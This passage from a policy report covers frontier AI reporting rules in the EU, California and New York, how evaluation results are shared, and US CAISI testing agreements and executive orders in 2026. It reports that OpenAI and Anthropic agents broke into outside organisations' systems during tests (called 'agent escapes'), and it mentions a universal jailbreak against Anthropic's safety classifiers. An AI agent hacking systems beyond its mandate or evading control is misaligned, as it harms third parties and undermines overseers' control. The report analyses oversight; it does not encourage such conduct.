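Companies that do not sign the Code must still follow the Act and explain to the AI Office how they plan to comply. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### California, New York and Illinois

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained such a model would be a frontier developer but not a large one.

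California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, but not to announce that they are training one. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a safety framework and review it every year.

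Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including unreleased ones. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

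The summaries are due every three months, unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable" schedule. The law does not specify their length or require test scores, so a company could write summaries with very little detail. It could not easily avoid the duty by assessing nothing, because its published framework must explain how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight.

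Even so, a California official could learn of a problem months before a launch if the company has found it and described it clearly enough in the summary.

| Filing | Who files | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Developer placing it on the EU market | European Commission | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will |
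| Safety and Security Framework | Signatory of the Code | AI Office | Confirmed within four weeks of the notice and two weeks before launch; sent within five business days |
| Model Report | Signatory of the Code | AI Office | By the EU launch, with a possible extension of 15 business days |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

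New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). After amendments this year, it follows California's law closely, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It also requires developers to register with the state starting in November 2026. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 analysis, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, suggests that a developer's California paperwork may not be enough there.

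### The federal rule that never took effect

For a short time, the US government had a broader reporting requirement than any of these states. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights and the results of red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

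Commerce ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Companies would have had to tell it every quarter whether they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report as well. Commerce would then have sent companies questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

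Critics doubted that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act to support routine reporting on commercial software. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal government lost its only general power to demand the results of dangerous-capability tests, so CAISI now has to ask developers for them.

### Compute or capability as the trigger

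Compute's great advantage is that a company can calculate it in advance. Two engineers with the same training plan should get nearly the same compute figure, whereas METR could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed its automated-research threshold, even with the company's own data. Legislators can attach a two-week deadline to a compute figure, and a regulator can check the figure against chip purchases and electricity bills.

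But compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy". DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest openly available models when it came out, yet by the calculation above its training compute was well below the EU threshold. Better training methods will let developers build more capable models with the same compute, and letting a finished model reason for longer can improve its answers without adding to its training compute.

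Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's outputs, weakens the measure further because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. For example, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 500-billion-parameter model above privately generated two trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 5.6 × 10^24 is well below the EU threshold, though the small model may have learned a good deal from a model above both thresholds. If the larger model had generated all 20 trillion tokens, that alone would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP and required a notice.

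New York's legislature tried to deal with this in June 2025 by passing a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Thresholds can also change. The European Commission can adjust the EU's thresholds through secondary legislation. California's legislators can change theirs, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to its definitions each year from 2027.

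Neither trigger is sufficient by itself. Compute is a suitable trigger for the first notice, from which a regulator learns which companies to watch. But the regulator cannot learn from compute that a model has turned out to be unusually good at designing pathogens. That would require a second notice, triggered by the company's own findings. The EU's Model Report comes closest to this, but its main deadline is the model's launch.

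### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent its first information requests the same month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the AI Office, dates the requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, which must be too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests to Borak by August 26 (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

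The requests came in two sets. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and the Commission did not name the recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some early coverage combined the two sets, making it look as though the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies about safety.

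Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Companies therefore have a practical reason to talk to the AI Office before it writes to them.

It is less clear whether a company could have ignored the letters. Mondaq describes information requests under the Act as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company need not answer a simple request but risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. For general-purpose models, however, the requests rest on Article 91, under which the provider "shall supply" the information,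 so a developer would be unwise to rely on the title and treat a reply as optional.

The Commission's tone hardened after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, it asked both companies about the incidents, including whether any organisations in the EU had been affected. Both replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

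In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such a request is a preliminary step that need not lead to a formal case, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the Commission as already investigating in October.

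A formal case would test whether the Act has a gap for internal models. The Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission could answer that developers of systemic-risk models must also assess risks from development, and that it considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main training run. That argument is stronger for a model the company later sold in Europe than for one it never released. If the Commission loses on this point, a developer could have to notify it of a planned model's size but not report what the model did during testing.

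## Choosing how much evaluation detail each recipient gets

For most of the notices described so far, the company decides how much of its test results to include. A company could tell California's emergency office only that a model did well on a biology test, or it could send the questions, the correct answers and every setting its testers used. Officials can check the company's conclusion only if they have the fuller account. But that account could also help a competitor, teach someone how to cause harm, or make the test useless for the next model.

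### What test results can give away

An information hazard is the harm that could follow if true information reached the wrong people. The score from a biology evaluation is rarely dangerous. The questions are more dangerous if they describe steps towards a weapon, and the answer key shows which steps work. Testers also try to get the best possible performance out of a model (elicitation), and a full account of their methods could help an attacker do the same. Experts also worry about "attention hazards", where even a vague finding prompts someone to try a kind of misuse they had not considered.

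A test also loses its value if its questions leak into the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks before release, describes its precautions in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do noticeably better on the tasks it has shared. It also adds "canary strings", distinctive sequences of characters that make leaked copies easier to find. It gives developers overall scores but withholds solutions even from them, so they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks.

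Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company withheld something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal from its public reports, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. It also tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

Companies sometimes leave out details that seem safe to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the others lacked. If one company could safely publish a kind of detail, another probably left it out for some reason other than danger. One of the paper's case studies explains how more information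 about human experts' scores would have made Gemini's results easier to interpret.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends tiers that reflect its member companies' early thinking, after discussions with outside experts. By default, companies share a detail more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so is safe.

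| Tier | Recipients | Details | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Public | Anyone | Research question, broad field, type of test, participants' expertise, model tested, harmless sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks | Outsiders can judge the results and repeat some of the work at little added risk |
| 2: Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models (who might misuse the model, and how), detailed methods and interpretation, elicitation methods | Experts can improve the tests and reproduce results without alerting attackers |
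| 3: Private | The developer and others responsible for containing the risk, including government agencies where appropriate | Specific vulnerabilities, biology training data, private test sets | The risks of wider sharing outweigh the benefits |

Government agencies appear in two of the tiers, so a company cannot prepare a single version for government. An agency that studies evaluation methods might get Tier 2 details, while one that has to respond to an unfixed vulnerability would need Tier 3 information. The company can share details of a vulnerability more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months. Until then, it can warn the trusted network that a model is exploitable without naming the model or the method.

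The experts disagreed most about elicitation. Many wanted companies to publish their methods, because a low score means little if the testers barely tried to draw out the model's capabilities. Others feared that publishing them would help attackers. As a compromise, the FMF suggests publishing the hours spent and general techniques, such as giving the model tools, and sharing the rest only with trusted recipients.

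The appropriate tier can also depend on the result. Some experts want companies to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since outsiders need to check the claim and publishing is less risky. If a model has crossed a threshold, the company may publish little more than its overall risk level. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives the public the least evidence about the most dangerous models. It may also fail, because readers who know the rule can guess from an unusually thin report that the model crossed a threshold.

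The brief is inconsistent about models already on the market. One passage recommends naming such a model even if the results are worrying, so that outside security experts can help. Another advises against naming a model with an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. A company whose marketed model has such a vulnerability would do better to withhold the model's name until it has fixed the problem, and then publish the name.

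The FMF does not seem to have revised the tiers. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) still calls them preliminary thinking, and no title on its *Publications* page, whose latest entry is from July 31, 2026, suggests a new version. That entry, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), gives companies a reason to report more than the tiers require. It warns that an AI agent combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that do not show when testers evaluate each separately. In the tiers, the FMF asks companies to name the model they tested but only suggests mentioning tools. A company that tested the model alone should say so, or readers may assume that the result also covers the combination.

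### Two earlier proposals

Two papers from 2024 had already addressed what information each recipient should get. One of them, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), proposed that developers give governments the most information, including details of a model's architecture, training data and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive risk assessments, incident reports, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and the plan is designed to keep commercial details from competitors.

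Under their "reciprocity" principle, a developer would receive information only if it also contributed some. They suggest removing a company's name from damaging reports before sending them to peers and experts, while agencies with good security would still see the name. They concede that other developers might guess the name from the kind of test, and that commercial and safety information are hard to separate, since a technique for aligning a model is both a safeguard and part of how the company builds its product.

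O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, focused more on getting findings to people who could act on them. After interviewing 66 experts, they adapted a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a software flaw tells those who can fix it before the public hears of it. In their scheme, a "finder", such as a developer or outside tester, reports a dangerous capability to a government "coordinator". The coordinator checks how serious the report is and passes it to "defenders", such as health officials, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order.

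In one scenario, academic researchers discover before release that a biological design tool has become much better at a dangerous task. The coordinator sends the finding to the lead agency for biological threats, which verifies it in a government laboratory. Health agencies then strengthen their defences, and DNA companies improve how they screen orders. The laboratory needs enough technical detail to repeat the test, but a DNA company mainly needs to know what its screening might miss.

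The two papers disagree about training details. O'Brien and colleagues would leave a model's architecture, datasets, and training and fine-tuning techniques out of reports, because thieves could use them to build a competing system. Kolt and colleagues would send the biology-related training data to governments, and the fine-tuning methods used in biological tests even to other developers. Leaving these details out of a first warning seems better, since a health official can act without knowing the architecture. But an institute that has to reproduce a score may need the fine-tuning method, which the company can send separately. For training data, the FMF suggests a middle course in which the company says publicly what it excluded, such as virology papers, without releasing the dataset.

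Developers have since adopted part of the first plan. The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) 2025 agreement covers "capabilities of concern", including those related to biological weapons (*FMF Information Sharing*). Only members take part, which resembles reciprocity, but sharing is voluntary, so a member can presumably receive warnings without offering any. The Future of Life Institute found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear (*Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Kolt and colleagues also proposed that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually by reporting in good faith, but the FMF has not announced such a scheme.

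There has been less progress on creating a coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to set one up and strengthen President Biden's reporting duty, but that duty no longer exists and CAISI does only part of a coordinator's job. They estimated that a coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That sum is four-fifths of CAISI's budget, which also has to pay for its evaluations.

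### How Anthropic divides a finding between readers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a single biology result can appear in several documents. The public may first see it in a system card, which Anthropic publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and behaviour. It can appear again in the next Risk Report, which also analyses how someone might misuse the model, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk.

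Anthropic's policy lets it redact the public Risk Report for reasons including to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from spreading, and protect someone's privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be vague. For example, if it removed the elicitation method from a biology result, readers would know that something was missing but might not know what it was.

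At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, and all staff with ordinary clearance get a version with minimal redactions. External reviewers must together receive every section, but Anthropic can give the biology section to one organisation and the security section to another. It can withhold material from reviewers only to obey a legal prohibition or preserve its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak.

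Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the company's reasoning and its redactions, including whether any redacted information matters to their disagreements with the report. They cannot reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company.

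This is a good way to check redactions, but Anthropic has to use it only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions hide information that an outside safety researcher would need to assess the overall risk. A heavily redacted report on a model that is dangerous only because of its biology skills therefore needs no external review unless the Trust requests one. Yet the case for secrecy is strongest in biology, and that is also where readers most need someone to check it.

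It is also unclear whether the next report will need a review. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, but that statement was about its research as a whole, so the company could argue that no existing model triggers the requirement. It can still commission a review voluntarily, as it did with METR.

### An invented example

The company, test and figures in this example are invented. A company tests a model on 200 private questions about troubleshooting ordinary laboratory work. The model answers 142 correctly, or 71%. Thirty biologists with doctorates and internet access average 62%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The testers spent 120 hours on elicitation. They gave the model a tool for searching scientific papers, let it attempt each question five times before choosing an answer, and fine-tuned a copy so that it would not refuse. The company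 concludes that it cannot rule out that the model has reached its biology threshold.

| Detail | Public | Peer developer | Testing institute | Cleared official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 71% of 200 questions | Also the score for each broad skill | Also the result of every attempt | 71%, with a plain statement of the uncertainty |
| Human baseline | 30 biologists with doctorates and internet access; average 62%, standard deviation 15 points | Also the time limit and instructions | Also each participant's answers, without names | The average, and what the comparison cannot show |
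| Questions | One harmless sample | Broad topics only | 150 questions with answers, on a secure system; the company keeps 50 private | None, unless a decision depends on them |
| Elicitation | 120 hours, with a search tool and repeated attempts | Also the tool settings and how the model chose its answers | Full procedure, including the fine-tuning | How much skill and effort someone would need to get the same results |
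| Possible misuse | Overall risk level | A general description | The full threat model, if the institute is assessing it | The full threat model, unfixed vulnerabilities and current safeguards |

The official has the highest clearance but gets less technical detail than the institute, because the institute has to repeat the test. The official has to decide whether to warn other agencies or prepare countermeasures, and 150 laboratory questions would not help with that. The peer developer wants to know whether its own model has the same problem. It does not need the questions to find out, because an independent evaluator could run the test on the developer's model and report only the overall score.

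The FMF's tiers would allow the company to publish only the overall risk level, since the model may have crossed a threshold. But the company has good reason to publish the figures too, because they would not help anyone make a weapon and readers can use them to check its claim. The standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, for the model's score and 15 / √30, or about 2.7, for the biologists' average. The nine-point gap between them has a standard error of roughly √(3.2² + 2.7²), or 4.2 points. The model probably did better than the biologists, but its advantage could be very small. Readers could not work this out if the company said only that the model "outperformed experts".

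If the model had scored 40%, the company might claim it was too weak to be dangerous. The company should then publish more about its elicitation, including how the testers chose their tools and whether further effort was still raising the score, since a low score could mean the testers stopped too early.

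## Giving United States government evaluators access before release

An evaluator who wants to repeat a company's test needs the model as well as the questions. In the United States, developers give CAISI their unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

### The agreements with five developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that courts usually will not enforce. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, and the two sides would together research ways to measure and reduce risks.

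CAISI renegotiated both agreements under the Trump administration. NIST's announcement of May 5, 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the new versions reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. NIST did not list the changes. One aim it gives is for the government to clearly understand "the state of international AI competition", so CAISI may also use a company's results to judge how far American models are ahead of foreign ones.

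In the same announcement, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer now took part, but this overlooks Meta. NIST does not seem to have announced a sixth agreement since.

### How CAISI tests a model

NIST has published only an outline of the procedure. CAISI's evaluators get access to a model before its release, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards. Like Anthropic's own testers, they use this version to measure the model's abilities. They still need the ordinary version to test how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

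Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which matters because a company cannot easily check its model's answers against secret weapons research. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, a policy proposal of June 2026, similarly lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, and secure computing among the things that no private company can replicate.

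In a classified test, the government may hold details that the developer's staff are not cleared to see, so it might have to tell the company that its model gave a dangerous answer without revealing the question. The company could then block the whole subject, but it would struggle to make a narrower fix. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might eventually let CAISI test a model with secret questions without the company seeing them or handing over the model's weights.

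After testing, the developer receives feedback and decides how to respond. NIST calls any resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can also keep testing after release, when the product may behave differently from the version it first tested.

### What CAISI found at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI. OpenAI had given CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI's staff used this access to learn how the system worked, and kept attacking it after its launch in July 2025.

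CAISI evaluators found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged in to. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

That is fast, but engineers can often repair a software flaw in a day once they know where it is. Removing a model's knowledge of biology is harder. Early access helped CAISI's staff find these flaws, but people were already using the product by then.

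CAISI and its British counterpart tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These separate programs monitor conversations and block dangerous weapons-related content. Anthropic gave the testers models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and the classifiers' scores. The testers found several weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that technique. It did not publish a repair time comparable to OpenAI's.

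These accounts are good evidence that CAISI can find problems a company's own staff have missed. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and both chose problems they had fixed. Neither account shows how often a company receives a finding and launches anyway. Both also concern weaknesses in safeguards, which are easier to discuss publicly than a finding that a model could help someone make a weapon.

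The institute used to publish more about capabilities. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart published a report on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges. The best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. But the report came out about two weeks after o1's release, so outsiders could not have used it to question the launch beforehand.

### What CAISI keeps private

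By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total is hard to interpret because NIST does not break it down by company, subject or whether testing came before release. Anthropic and OpenAI probably did not release 40 major models between them in that time, so CAISI may have counted several rounds of testing on the same model or included models from other developers.

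CAISI has not published the full text of the agreements, a list of the models it has tested or most of its results. Outsiders therefore cannot find out how many days CAISI usually gets with a model, what happens if a company disputes a finding, or whether any finding has ever delayed a launch. Some test results are kept secret for good reasons, but those reasons hardly apply to a clause about how many days' notice a company gives. CAISI could publish a standard agreement with the commercial terms removed.

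The rules on who may use a model without guardrails are especially important. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, as Tom's Hardware reports. Yet Anthropic has given CAISI models without those guardrails for testing, and evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests. The agreement presumably limits them to testing, but only the parties can check this.

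### President Trump's order of June 2026

The day before CAISI announced its new agreements, news reports said that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Mythos prompted this. The White House instead prepared a voluntary scheme and invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, but then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight.

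On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a slightly different version of the May draft. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. The draft would have allowed up to 90, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director determines whether a model meets that threshold.

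They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

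Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on March 1, 2027 and to the public on April 1. The government's access could begin as early as January 30, 61 days before the public launch. But 30 days is the maximum, so the company could offer only three and still comply with the order. The order sets no separate period for a company that skips the trusted partners and releases its model directly to the public.

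The order is narrower than CAISI's agreements in that a model becomes "covered" only because of its hacking abilities. If a model is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can't use the order to offer early access, though CAISI could still test the model under an agreement.

The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, and BGR notes that the May draft lacked even this requirement. A developer with a strong hacking model may therefore have to deal with both CAISI and the lead agencies. The order does not specify whether giving CAISI access satisfies the framework. A developer should ask both CAISI and the lead agencies for a written answer before it schedules a launch, since two consecutive rounds of testing could take much longer than one.

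Critics wanted more than a voluntary scheme. Senator Bernie Sanders said in a statement that the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group The Alliance for Secure AI, argued that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily".

### The talks on release standards

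The administration then had to agree the details with the companies. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that by early July the administration was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, and that an announcement could come within a week. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines, and clarify who could get access to a model in the United States and abroad.

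The announcement took longer than that. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House on August 4, three days after the order's deadline, to discuss the framework.

The smaller developers have good reason to complain that the framework is unpublished, because a company cannot easily volunteer for a process whose terms it has not seen. The government may need to keep its hacking benchmarks classified so that nobody can train a model to do badly on them, but it has less reason to hide the timetable or which office to contact. For now, the best place to start for a developer that was not at the meeting is probably CAISI, the government's official contact for testing.

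### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Six companies made further promises at the White House on September 29, 2026, by signing the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

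The Joint Commitment's four points deal with how each company checks itself:

- The company adopts internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment.
- It gives the responsible staff enough authority to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes.
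- Independent auditors assess whether the systems are working as intended.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews internal reports on the controls.

Judging by Duball's description in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, none of these points requires a company to tell the government anything. The internal reports go to the board, and the companies do not promise to send an auditor's findings to CAISI. The one-page text also provides for regular meetings, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). A company could raise a worrying result at a meeting, but it has not promised to.

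The Joint Commitment is weaker in this respect than the White House commitments of 2023, in which companies promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments. Five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had made that earlier promise and are arguably still obliged to give the government such information.

The companies with CAISI agreements and the signatories of the Joint Commitment overlap only partly.

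| Company | Announced agreement with CAISI | Signed the Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes |
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes |
| Google | May 2026, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
| xAI | May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | No |
| Meta | None in the May 2026 announcement | Yes |
| Nvidia | None in the May 2026 announcement | Yes |

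The White House announced no way of enforcing the Joint Commitment, which President Trump described as "morally binding". Zuckerberg told reporters that the commitment was "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

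One of those questions is what happens when a company ignores its own staff. Duball cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI had disregarded employees' cybersecurity concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the Joint Commitment, a similar warning might reach an auditor or the board committee. Officials would hear about it only if someone at the company told them or another law required a report.

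On October 4 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista found nothing in the published material that gave it a role in enforcing the Joint Commitment. It may still affect what companies have to tell the government. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it is expected to examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and it has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. If that period began with the announcement, its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

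### Should access stay voluntary?

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and change. CAISI added three developers in a single announcement, and NIST says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, by contrast, was never finalized.

Companies may also be more candid with an agency that cannot punish them. Anthropic gave its testers unprotected models and internal documents about its safeguards. A company might share much less with a regulator that could use the same documents to justify a fine. Its lawyers would probably want to review each disclosure, which would slow the frequent technical conversations that make this testing productive.

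This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody has compared CAISI's voluntary access with compulsory access to the same kind of model, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. Other industries have found ways to encourage candour while keeping compulsory powers. American pilots, for example, can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator often waives penalties for unintentional violations but can still ground aircraft.

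The main argument against relying on voluntary access is that CAISI cannot stop a release. If it found ten days before a launch that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, it could warn the company and other agencies, but the company could still launch on schedule. A careful developer would presumably wait, but a less careful one might launch anyway, or might never have offered the model for testing.

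The government can put pressure on a company without any licensing power. The Pentagon took action against Anthropic, for example, and President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a six-month period for phasing out the government's use of the company's tools. This kind of pressure is harder for a company to predict than the effect of a written rule, and it may have nothing to do with whether the company's models are safe.

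CAISI's leadership has been exposed to the same politics. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the post. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A Commerce Department official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start, so his departure is weaker evidence of political interference than Burns's.

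Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in November. Companies deciding how much to show CAISI therefore cannot know who will run it when the tests finish, or how much of what they share will reach the White House.

A law establishing CAISI would make it harder for an administration to close or redirect it. Congress considered two such bills in 2024, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Committees approved both, but neither became law. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that lawmakers had drafted further legislation to give CAISI a permanent legal basis but had not passed any of it.

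In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions it among the competing proposals for a federal approach. Any such bill is unlikely to pass, because House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive", according to Duball, and President Trump opposes federal AI regulation.

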